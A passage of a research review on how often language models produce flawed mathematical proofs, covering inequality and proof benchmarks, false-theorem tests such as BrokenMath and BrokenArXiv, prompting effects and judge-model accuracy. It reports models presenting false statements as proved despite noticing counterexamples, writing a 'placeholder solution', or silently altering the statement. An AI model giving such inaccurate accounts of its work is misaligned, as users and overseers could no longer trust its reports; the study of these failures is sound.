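| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.0%, 4.5% | 73.0%, 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5%, 8.0% | 68.0%, 7.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro probably ran out of tokens before answering most problems under the lower limit, so much of its gain may come from finishing more of them. DeepSeek-R1 also gave many more right answers under the higher limit, but few of the extra solutions were sound. A higher limit therefore helps some models much more than others.

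These scores are now out of date. The leaderboard's most recent entries date from August 2025, and GPT-5 leads it with a step-wise accuracy of 47 percent. About seven in ten of GPT-5's right answers had no errors in their steps, compared with one in twelve for Grok 3 mini. Not every newer model improved in this way. Grok 4 had the highest final-answer accuracy on the leaderboard, 76 percent, but a step-wise accuracy of only 8 percent. That 68-point gap is larger than any in the original paper.

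The mix of flaws changed as well. Across the original 29 models, 85 percent of solutions had a logical gap, and 60 percent treated toy cases as proof of the general claim. For GPT-5 with the higher limit, 31 percent had a logical gap, and 4.5 percent generalised from toy cases.

Scores for a single flaw can mislead because a solution that stops early has fewer chances to contain that flaw. Google's small Gemma-2-9B model passed the rounding check on every problem and the calculation check on 99 percent of them, yet its step-wise accuracy was zero.

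More recent systems do far better when a proof assistant checks their work. In 2025, the best formal prover on IneqMath's project page solved 14 percent of the benchmark's problems in Lean, with 32 attempts at each. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a system that proved 175 of 186 inequalities (94 percent) from four other collections, including 68 of 74 taken from research papers and from Flyspeck, a large formal proof project. Because the problems differ, the two percentages are only a rough measure of progress. They also don't measure hallucination, because Lean rejects invalid proofs and a failure means only that the system found no valid one.

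### School and university proofs

Guo and colleagues graded whole proofs instead of short answers. Their RFMDataset has 52 middle-school, 88 high-school and 60 undergraduate problems. Each of eleven models wrote one proof per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs. The best score was 59.5 percent, for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

A judge model might favour proofs written by models from its own family, so its verdicts need to be checked against human labels. Guo and colleagues labelled 240 proofs by hand, and their labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the judge's verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement. The overall results were similar with GPT-5 as the judge.

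The judge could attach several labels to one wrong proof. These are the average shares of wrong proofs with each label for ten of the models:

| Failure | Meaning | Share of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | 54% |
| Logic violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% |
| Vague argument | Intuition or "obviously" replaces a reason | 32% |
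| Hidden assumption | A theorem or operation lacks its conditions | 28% |
| Invalid construction | An object cannot exist or lacks a needed property | 8% |
| Overgeneralisation | A few cases stand in for all | 7% |
| Boundary neglect | Endpoints or edge cases are missing | 7% |
| Circular reasoning | The proof assumes its conclusion | 5% |
| Transformation error | The proof addresses a different or weaker statement | 3% |
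| Wrong division | The cases overlap or leave one out | 1% |
| Other | None of the above | 13% |

The shares add up to 202 percent, so wrong proofs had about two labels on average. The shares also vary by model. Logic violations appeared in 71 percent of wrong proofs by OpenAI's o4-mini, but in 36 percent of those by the later of two Gemini 2.5 Pro versions. Because o4-mini also failed more often, the gap is wider among all proofs, at about 56 percent for o4-mini and 15 percent for Gemini.

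Averaged over the eleven models, accuracy rose from 28 percent on middle-school problems to 30 percent on high-school problems and 37 percent on undergraduate problems. Nine of the eleven did better on undergraduate problems than on middle-school ones. One possible reason is that undergraduate proofs often follow standard textbook patterns. Another is geometry, where accuracy was lowest, at 20 percent. Guo and colleagues had told the models not to use coordinates there, which ruled out a method that turns many geometry problems into routine algebra. Accuracy was also low in probability (25 percent) and combinatorics (26 percent), and it was highest in set theory (41 percent).

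The researchers also rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 4 within its school level. Accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, but the same four failures (incomplete proofs, logic violations, vague arguments and hidden assumptions) dominated at every difficulty.

### Entropy inequalities with many variables

*Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in information theory where a program can check every step exactly, which is proving Shannon-type inequalities. A Shannon-type inequality follows from the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative, together with any conditions given in the problem.

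Each proof starts with an expression that should be at least zero and subtracts terms that cannot be negative. If nothing remains, the expression equals the sum of those terms, so it cannot be negative either.

For example, take three random quantities and write H(X,Y) for the entropy of the pair X and Y. The target is

H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) + H(X,Z) − 2H(X,Y,Z) ≥ 0.

A suitable term is I(X;Z|Y), which written out in full is

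I(X;Z|Y) = H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) − H(Y) − H(X,Y,Z).

Subtracting it from the target leaves

H(X,Z) + H(Y) − H(X,Y,Z).

This remainder is exactly I(Y;X,Z), the information that Y gives about the pair X and Z. Subtracting that leaves zero, which completes the proof.

As a numerical check, if X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is their exclusive-or, each pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three together. The target is then 6 − 4 = 2 bits. The two subtracted terms are 1 bit each, which agrees.

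The same example shows the error in a reversed step. Writing the basic inequality backwards gives H(Y) + H(X,Y,Z) ≥ H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z). Here that becomes 1 + 2 ≥ 2 + 2, which is false.

The test had 60 such inequalities with 10 to 15 variables. One with 14 variables has 22 terms and can be proved in seven subtractions. GPT-5.5 proved one of the 60 without help (1.7 percent), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved none. Psitip, a symbolic solver for information theory, proved 20 (33.3 percent) with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. A small language model tuned for this task and combined with a search program proved 51 (85 percent).

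| Variables | Tuned model with search | Psitip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 11 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 13 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 14 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 15 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Psitip looks for a combination of basic inequalities that adds up to the target. There are 11,530 basic inequalities for 10 variables and 860,175 for 15, so the calculation soon becomes too large. The tuned model avoids that list by proposing one term to subtract at a time. A program checks the form of each proposal and computes what remains. The search keeps 32 partial proofs, preferring those whose remaining negative coefficients are smallest in total. When the researchers ranked partial proofs at random instead, the number solved in a set of 30 easier problems fell from 25 to 7.

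The comparison with GPT-5.5 is uneven because the tuned model had a search program and had trained on inequalities from the same generator as the test, though with at most nine variables. GPT-5.5 had neither advantage. Wong and colleagues also tried two other general-purpose models inside the search program. On five problems with three or five variables, DeepSeek V3.2 proved one and GPT-5.4 mini proved none, partly because many of their proposals had the wrong format.

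These failure rates do not measure how often the models hallucinate. The checker accepts only positive multiples of nonnegative terms or of the problem's conditions, so the tuned model's proofs cannot contain a reversed inequality. That model failed when it ran out of useful steps. Wong and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-5.5's 59 failures were false proofs and how many were unfinished.

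### Olympiad proofs in 2026

*ComBench* graded 400 proofs from each model. GPT-5.5 fell short of full credit on 43.5 percent of its proofs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50.8 percent, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 61.2 percent. Across all the models tested, 11 percent of the shortfalls were formatting problems or proofs that received no score, and most of the rest were mathematical.

A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad can follow many failed attempts, so it doesn't necessarily mean a much lower error rate. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes 128 proofs of a problem in its first round and has the model check each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks are usable and every usable check gives the proof full marks. If no proof passes, it refines the 32 best and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

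If each independent attempt had a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct proof among 128 would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72 percent. A system that could recognise the correct proof would then solve most such problems, even though 99 percent of its attempts were wrong. The final score therefore depends on both the error rate of a single attempt and how well the system selects among attempts.

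University-level material can be easier for a model than olympiad problems. *GTBench* (2026) tested models on graduate-level proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Human experts judged 81 percent of GPT-5's proofs correct, and a judge model put the figure at 82 percent. Every other model tested was right less than a third of the time. The human experts judged none of Llama 3.3 70B's proofs correct.

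### Research problems in 2026

First Proof's second batch had ten problems, each with a contributor's proof of at most eight pages. Abouzaid and colleagues report that, for seven of them, referees rated at least one solution as essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Two more had a solution that might work after major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the tenth, a metric geometry problem. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right.

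These problems were not a random sample of research mathematics. Before the test, contributors tried them on several models, including standard versions of GPT-5.5, with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the ten. The organisers also dropped two candidate problems that followed quickly from published results. A mathematician who brings everyday questions to a model might therefore see fewer errors.

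The third batch, released in October, allowed contributors' proofs of up to twelve pages and scored correctness from −1 to 1. An incorrect solution could lose points, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result received zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. By that standard, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

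Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved 30 percent of the problems, but because it declined to submit five solutions, 60 percent of those it did submit were correct. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished proof needs the 60 percent figure. The 30 percent figure may matter more when choosing a system to attack a new problem.

The best score rose between the two batches, but the problems and the scoring also changed. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the results into one success rate. Nine of its authors also developed or led the UCLA system in the second batch, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

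Unsolved problems are harder still. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Because Lean checked the proofs, the score measures how often the model found a valid proof, not how often it would have written a false one in prose.

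### Do any studies count the three errors separately?

None of these studies gives comparable counts of all three errors. RFMDataset comes closest to setting an upper limit for reversed inequalities. Its judge labelled 44 percent of the wrong proofs as breaking a rule of logic or algebra. Every reversed inequality breaks such a rule, so if the judge labelled proofs consistently, at most 44 percent of the wrong proofs contained one. The true share is probably much lower, because the label covers many other mistakes.

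The "hidden assumption" label, at 28 percent, covers most misapplied theorems, but also operations that involve no named theorem. It would not cover a theorem quoted in a false version. Dropped constraints have no label of their own, so some would count as boundary neglect and others as transformation errors.

*ComBench* assigns one primary reason to each proof that falls short. The most common, at 41.2 percent, is a missing core mechanism, which means the proof lacks the main idea. A wrong mathematical target accounts for 20 percent and a false lemma for 9.8 percent. A dropped constraint could lead to a wrong target, and a misquoted theorem could appear as a false lemma, but neither class is limited to those errors. A proof that lacks the main idea and also reverses an inequality counts only once, so the figures can omit smaller mistakes.

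On average, the 29 models gave wrong answers to 61 percent of the relation problems in IneqMath. This figure doesn't measure how often models reverse an inequality, because it also counts answering > where ≥ is correct and running out of tokens before giving an answer. A model can also choose the right relation at the end of a proof that contains a reversed inequality.

Yoshida and colleagues' classification also has no category for reversed inequalities. Kong and colleagues found only two misapplied theorems in 94 failed proofs. This does not imply that the error is rarer in their sample than in RFMDataset, because one study may record every flaw and another only the main one, and "hidden assumption" is a much broader label than "misapplied theorem".

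Error rates need a common denominator to be useful. If one of a proof's 40 inequalities is reversed, the error rate is 2.5 percent per inequality but 100 percent per proof.

### Difficulty or unfamiliar material?

Comparing one model's results on different tests removes some of the differences between studies.

| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Graduate graph theory | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Olympiad inequalities | 47% |
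| GPT-5.5 | Olympiad combinatorics | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Entropy inequalities with 10 to 15 variables | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished research problems with known solutions | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected open Erdős problems | 3% |

The graders, formats and budgets still differ, so the exact gaps mean little. But as expected, GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often on problems that mathematicians had already solved than on ones they had been unable to solve for years. GPT-5's results again show that problems in a graduate subject can be easier for a model than problems written for school pupils.

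Familiarity may explain part of this. In First Proof's second batch, systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of the four systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting the contributor's earlier proof of a similar theorem. The tuned entropy model also succeeded on problems from the same generator as its training data.

But models sometimes succeed with unfamiliar material. One system solved the problem about invariant distributions with a new approach that impressed the referees. Abouzaid and colleagues also saw arguments that differed from the human proofs for two other problems. Difficulty and familiarity are hard to separate, because a problem is usually easier for someone who has seen its method before.

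Problem size is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. The tuned model proved only 16 of 30 entropy inequalities with eight to ten variables, even with the best search settings. Wong and colleagues chose these problems because an earlier version of the model had either failed on them or needed a very large search. They made the larger problems in the main test by relabelling the variables of 10-variable ones, which may be why success did not fall steadily as the number of variables rose.

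### How small error rates add up in long proofs

Even if every step is equally easy, a longer proof has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step is false with probability p, independently of the others. Then a proof with n steps is free of errors with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a proof of 10 steps is clean about 90 percent of the time. For 100 steps the figure is

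0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so only about 37 percent of such proofs are clean. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent per step raises this to about 90 percent.

The share of error-free proofs depends heavily on whether errors occur independently. If proofs have 100 steps and 1 percent of steps contain an error, there is on average one error per proof, however the errors are distributed. But 90 percent of proofs would be error-free if errors always came ten to a proof, and none would be if every proof had exactly one.

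Errors probably cluster, since some steps are much harder than others. Suppose 99 routine steps each have an error rate of 0.1 percent, and one difficult step fails half the time. The proof then has no errors about 45 percent of the time. Adding another 100 routine steps would lower this only to 41 percent, but adding a second difficult step instead would halve it to 23 percent.

This second model fits the olympiad and research results better. A missing main idea was the most common failure in *ComBench*, and First Proof's referees often found careful routine work around an unjustified central step. But in *GTBench*, most failures were mistakes in carrying out a correct method. The simple compounding calculation may therefore be more useful for long proofs by standard methods, where the main danger is a slip in one step.

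## How much does the prompt change the error rate?

Language models asked to prove a false statement often write a proof of it. Woodruff and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and report that their Gemini models tended to fill the gaps in such proofs with confident but vague arguments. In a controlled test of models from 2025, adding one instruction to the prompt cut the share of false statements that a model "proved" by 34 percentage points, but no prompt brought it to zero.

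To counter the bias, Woodruff and colleagues recommend a neutral prompt that asks the model to "prove or refute" a statement, without suggesting that it is true. They do not explain the bias. One guess is that textbook exercises beginning "Show that" are nearly always true, so a proof almost always follows those words in training data.

The bias is not absolute, since Gemini objected when the researchers proposed a shortcut that dropped the Boolean constraint. In another case study, they asked Gemini to find and solve an open question in a paper, without saying whether to prove or refute it. Gemini chose a conjecture about a greedy method in which items arrive in random order and each goes to the recipient who gains most from it. The conjecture states that a second copy of an item, placed at the end of the order, adds no more value on average than the original would if moved there. Gemini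 refuted this with an example of three items and two recipients, where the copies add about 20.43 in total and the moved items 20.3. The researchers confirmed the arithmetic but did not also ask Gemini to prove the conjecture, so the example does not show how much the prompt's wording mattered.

### False theorems in BrokenMath

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured the bias with competition problems from 2025. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each problem to ask for a proof of something plausible but false, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the rewritten problems. Of the 501 problems in the final set, 318 originally asked for a proof and 183 for a final answer.

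One of the originals asks for the radius of the circle through the corners of a hexagon with sides √5, 3, √20, √5, 3 and √20, in that order. The altered version asks for a proof that the radius is less than 3. In a circle of radius 3, sides of these three lengths span arcs of about 44°, 60° and 96°, so all six would need about 400°, which is more than the 360° in a circle. In a smaller circle, each side would span an even larger angle. The radius must therefore be more than 3, and its exact value is (1 + √31)/2, or about 3.28. A model that "proves" the altered version has reached a reversed inequality.

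The standard prompt already told models to explain every step and to say clearly when they were unsure of one. A majority vote of five GPT-5-mini verdicts classified each response and matched human labels on 95 percent of 240 responses. The table gives the share of altered statements that each model claimed to prove. The last two columns cover only the problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model could prove the original theorem.

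| Model | All problems | Original theorem proved | Original theorem not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Most models did much worse on altered versions of theorems they could not prove, presumably because it is harder to see why an altered theorem is false without understanding why the original is true. But even when GPT-5 could prove the original theorem, it "proved" the altered version about one time in five. The division between theorems a model could and could not prove is approximate, because another language model graded the original proofs.

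These rates are weak evidence about reversed inequalities in particular, because Petrov and colleagues left out many altered inequalities as too easy to disprove. Altering an inequality also doesn't always make it false. In one of three problems they later removed, the rewriting had weakened a bound, which left the statement true.

A model can also find the flaw and write the proof anyway. In one problem, each person in a group throws a water balloon to a friend every round until someone holds more than one. The original theorem states that if the game never ends, everyone has the same number of friends. The altered version states that at least two people must have different numbers. In its reasoning, Qwen3-4B found a counterexample in which two people, each with one friend, throw their balloons to each other forever. It then guessed that the problem had a hidden assumption, such as a minimum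 of three people, but its final answer still presented the false statement as proved.

Petrov and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each altered statement, which is true, and it tried to in 97.7 percent of cases. They conclude that the instruction determines whether the model argues for a statement or its opposite. This seems right, but the experiment measured only what the model attempted, not whether it succeeded, so it does not show that the model could identify the true statement.

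The earlier conversation can also raise the error rate. In a further experiment, the researchers edited the chat so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, then asked for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as before, but the rate at which the weaker models "proved" false theorems rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. A mathematician who asks a model for a lemma and then for its proof creates a similar situation.

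### Which instructions reduce false proofs?

Petrov and colleagues tried the most variations on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Method | False statements "proved" |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 55.5% |
| Tell the model that it need not conform to a faulty problem | 49.4% |
| Have it judge the statement on simple cases, then prove or disprove it | 44.6% |
| Have it say if the statement is unprovable and try to recover a correct one | 43.7% |
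| Have it check and revise its proof repeatedly | 43.1% |
| The same repeated checks, with a warning about false statements | 32.1% |

The prompt in the third row is the closest to neutral, and it removed about a fifth of the false proofs. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the results between 43 and 45 percent are indistinguishable. The combination in the last row was clearly better than either of its parts. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate only to 50.9 percent, so adding a sentence or two to the prompt reduced errors more than that training did.

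The effect depends heavily on the model. The instruction to identify unprovable statements helped DeepSeek V3.1 most, lowering its error rate from 70.1 to about 36 percent, close to the rates of the best models under the standard prompt. Petrov and colleagues do not report how these instructions affected proofs of true theorems. They might lead a model to reject some true theorems as well.

### Neutral prompts at research level

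In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which uses false versions of results from recent research papers. The usual prompt is "Try to prove the following statement". For the 56 problems from March 2026, they also tried a prompt that allowed a disproof and required a verdict of true or false. They ran it on both the false statements and the true originals.

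| Model | True statements judged correctly | False statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 60.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 41.1% |

All three models still leaned towards "true", so a neutral prompt weakens the bias at best. The two weaker models did about as well as random guessing.

Under the usual prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.8 percent on the false statements, even though it could get full marks by admitting that it could not prove them. This score is not directly comparable with the one under the neutral prompt, which required a verdict, so some correct answers there will have been guesses. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the wording mattered.

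Some of these false statements were easy to refute. One concerned a puzzle in which all lamps start on, pressing a lamp switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn them all off. The statement was that pressing every lamp is the only solution exactly when each lamp has an even number of neighbours and there is an odd number of ways to pair off all the lamps with neighbours. Four lamps in a ring are a counterexample, because pressing all four is the only solution but there are two ways to pair them off. Most models found this example. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in three of four attempts. In one it claimed to prove the statement, and in the other two it corrected the statement without saying so.

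### Do newer models still need a neutral prompt?

The newest models have improved more than any prompt improved the older ones. In August 2026, BrokenArXiv switched to claims that recent papers had refuted, such as disproved conjectures. In 168 responses to that edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. Even if the responses were independent, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.8 percent.

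A model could achieve the same result by refusing to prove anything, so Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol true statements from the September edition. The model gave 106 responses to true statements and 106 to false ones.

| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 66% | 2% |
| Admits that the proof is incomplete | 32% | 46% |
| Rejects the statement | 2% | 52% |

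When this model claims to have proved a statement, the statement is probably true, but the probability depends on what people ask it to prove. If half of the statements they give it are true, about 97 percent of its claimed proofs are of true statements. If only one in ten is true, as might happen with speculative conjectures, the figure falls to about 80 percent. The proof of a true statement can also contain errors, which this test does not detect.

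The drawback is that the model did not claim a full proof for about a third of the true statements. Some of these were probably too hard for it, and a more insistent prompt might have produced faulty proofs of those instead.

GPT-6.1 Sol rejected a true statement twice and "proved" a false one twice, all on the same question. Each time, it relied on a 1996 theorem to which a new paper had just found a counterexample. Asking it to "prove or refute" would not have helped, because the published theorem supported the wrong answer.

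Other recent models still have the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8 percent in October and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0 percent, both below the 66.7 percent that a model would score under the current rules by always saying it could not prove the statement. Dekoninck and colleagues have not published a comparison of neutral and ordinary prompts for these newer models.

### Relevant theorems and self-refinement

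A lower rate of false proofs can simply mean that a model declines more often. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* instead measures step-wise accuracy, which a model cannot raise by declining. Giving models relevant theorems raised step-wise accuracy by up to 11 percentage points, with the largest gain for OpenAI's o3-mini. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise its solutions in response to criticism raised it by 5 points.

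The gain from including theorems in the prompt is probably an upper limit for research use, because the researchers already knew which theorems would help, and a mathematician with an open problem usually does not.

Self-refinement improved some models' scores on BrokenArXiv much more than others'. Dekoninck and colleagues let models criticise and revise their proofs up to twice. On the March problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8 to 34.8 percent and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1 to 27.8 percent, but GLM 5.1's rose only from 12.1 to 12.5 percent. The main failure was that models tried to repair the proof when they should have rejected the statement, which may polish a false proof without correcting it.

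### Sampling several attempts

Generating several responses helps only if at least one is good and the model can identify it. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write four responses to each problem and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. This lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 8.4 for Qwen3-235B. Perfect selection would have lowered it much more, but the models often chose a false proof over a response that pointed out what was wrong.

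All four of Qwen3-4B's attempts failed on roughly 40 percent of the problems, so even a perfect selector would have returned false proofs for those. If the attempts had been independent, all four would have failed on only 0.555⁴, or about 9 percent. The model evidently produces false proofs of the same statements repeatedly, so four matching proofs are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

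Asking for a confidence score did not provide a reliable way to choose among responses. The researchers drew 16 responses per problem and kept either the most or the least confident one. The best result, a drop of 6.4 points for Qwen3-235B, came from keeping the least confident response. For both Qwen models, confidence scores were higher on false proofs than on other responses.

### Rigour, lemmas and missing papers

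Some popular advice is based on researchers' impressions. Woodruff and colleagues describe several prompts meant to elicit rigour. Under one, the model must label its work as either a complete proof or partial progress, and tag every gap. Under another, it must pinpoint where a proof stalls and suggest how to continue. Such prompts give the model an acceptable alternative to bluffing, which is a sensible response to the grading incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe.

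The researchers who studied the chain of learners found the second of these prompts especially helpful. Gemini's faulty first proof was one long argument. They used the prompt in the fresh session that produced a correct proof, and again for the final version. For that version, Gemini reused the correct parts and divided the proof into lemmas. Short lemmas are easier to check, but the researchers changed the session, the prompt and later the theorem itself, and ran no comparisons, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

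*BrokenMath* gives a reason not to expect too much from asking for rigour. Its standard prompt asked for careful steps and openly stated doubts, yet GPT-5 still "proved" more than a quarter of the false statements. The effect of these requests is unknown because no version of the prompt omitted them. They may have prevented some false proofs, but they also ensured that the remaining ones came with detailed explanations. For one geometry problem, GPT-OSS-120B concluded in its reasoning that the statement was wrong, decided to write a "placeholder solution", and then presented the statement as its result.

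A demand for rigour can also make a model give up too soon. In the work on Steiner trees, Gemini sometimes avoided the Kirszbraun extension theorem and abandoned an approach that would have worked. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the theorem as too advanced for the task, or that the prompt's warnings against hallucination may have made it too cautious. They recommend removing the source paper from the prompt, as they did when a model refused to attempt an open problem.

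Removing the paper usually got the model to engage, but Woodruff and colleagues give no counts, and a model that tries more often can also fail more often. Removing it also takes away the exact statements of related results, which had helped Gemini write correct proofs in specialised fields, and hides that the statement is only a conjecture, which is a good reason to doubt it. A neutral prompt therefore seems particularly worthwhile when the paper is removed, though Woodruff and colleagues did not test the two together.

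### Single answers and a longer search

*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (Fish, 2026) compares prompts on an open problem in economics. A planner chooses which of g goods to offer, and each person uses their favourite among them. The menu is stable if at least t people use each offered good and, for each missing good, fewer than u people prefer it to everything on offer. Suppose nine people rank three goods, three in each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. If t = 4 and u = 6, no menu is stable. With only A on offer, six people prefer C. With A and B, only three people use B, and with all three, each good has only three users. The other menus fail in the same ways.

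The problem is to find how large the ratio (u − 1)/(t − 1) must be to guarantee a stable menu. An example without a stable menu gives a lower bound, and a general proof gives an upper bound. For seven or more goods, Fish and two co-authors had earlier found a lower bound of about 2.09 and an upper bound of roughly g − 2.

Fish asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve each bound ten times, five with hints about promising directions and five without. For the lower bound, the hints saved about 18 minutes per answer but did not improve the results. In each group, four answers reached 2.5 and one reached about 2.33. For the upper bound, eight of the ten answers were nearly trivial improvements. The other two both came with hints, and the best lowered the bound to about g/2 + log₂(g + 1), which for 100 goods is about 57 instead of 98. One answer without hints claimed a bound of g − 3, but it had added an assumption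 that made the problem much easier.

The longer search used a Claude model as a supervisor, which read each result and wrote the next prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro. Fish ran it three times for ten turns each. One run, which started with the hints for the lower bound, reached about 2.67 on its fifth turn, better than any single answer. That took about six hours, compared with five hours for the five single answers with the same hints. The run continued for another 13 hours without improving. The other two runs got stuck, partly because the supervisor kept suggesting small or overly specific steps. Each starting prompt was run only once, and the tools differed somewhat from those used for the single answers, so this result is suggestive at best.

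The invalid proof came from a single answer in a separate experiment. Fish gave GPT-5.5 Pro an old manuscript on the problem, which conjectured that a ratio of 2 always guarantees a stable menu. The conjecture is false, and in three attempts the model never found a lower bound above 2. Fish suspected that the conjecture was the reason, and added a sentence telling the model to ignore it as "likely false". Two of three new attempts again stopped at 2. In the third, the model claimed that the necessary ratio grows without limit as the number of goods increases, and gave an invalid proof.

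The claim may still be true, since no known upper bound rules it out. The rest of the prompt may have contributed to the error by telling the model to keep working until it had a better bound and not to report partial progress, which could discourage it from flagging gaps. But all the single-answer prompts contained a similar instruction, and with three attempts on each side, the one invalid proof could be due to chance.

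## How well do other models and people catch these errors?

On competition proofs, the best judge models agree with a human grader about as often as two human graders agree with each other. They do worse on harder material. In a July 2026 test on university-level proofs that were difficult to judge, every model accepted at least a quarter of the invalid ones. Expert human graders of competition proofs seem to get about one verdict in twenty wrong. No study gives separate detection rates for reversed inequalities, misapplied theorems and dropped constraints.

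### How a judge model grades a proof

A judge model receives a problem, a proof and grading instructions, and the choice of instructions matters a lot. The instructions specify whether the model should give a verdict (valid or invalid) or a mark, and may include a reference solution and a marking scheme.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, asked models for a simple verdict on each of 292 proofs of competition problems. GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five GPT-5 verdicts matched it 90.8 percent. Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution made almost no difference.

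Assigning accurate marks is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The measure of agreement is 1 if two graders always give the same mark and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one.

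Two experts scored 0.76 on this measure. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. A judge with no reference has to work out what a full solution requires before it can decide how complete a proof is.

A reference solution can also lead a judge model to reject a correct proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that a judge model had flagged as wrong, and confirmed 26 of the errors. The other three proofs were correct, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof and treated a case they left out as a gap.

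Some judge models accept false problem statements. One task in *QEDBENCH* (2026) is to prove that two statements about networks are equivalent, although only one implies the other. Strong models gave a counterexample, and judge models deducted marks from them for not following the instructions. For a false statement in algebra, human graders gave zero to solutions that claimed to prove it, while the judge models rewarded them. A judge's instructions should therefore allow for the statement being false, as a neutral prompt does for a prover.

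### Missed errors and false alarms

A judge can pass an invalid proof, which is a missed error, or reject a valid one, which is a false alarm. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 90 of 100 proofs are invalid, a judge that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time but is useless for telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

Kong and colleagues report the two rates separately. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled 888 model-written proofs, and 11 models then judged them. The last column below gives the share of invalid proofs that a judge rejected with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis.

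| Judge | Invalid proofs passed | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but its explanation was wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of those rejections. This makes it good enough for filtering proofs but not for repairing them.

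These rates are probably worse than a mathematician would see on an ordinary mix of proofs, because Kong and colleagues had another model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those it judged inconsistently. Newer models may also do better.

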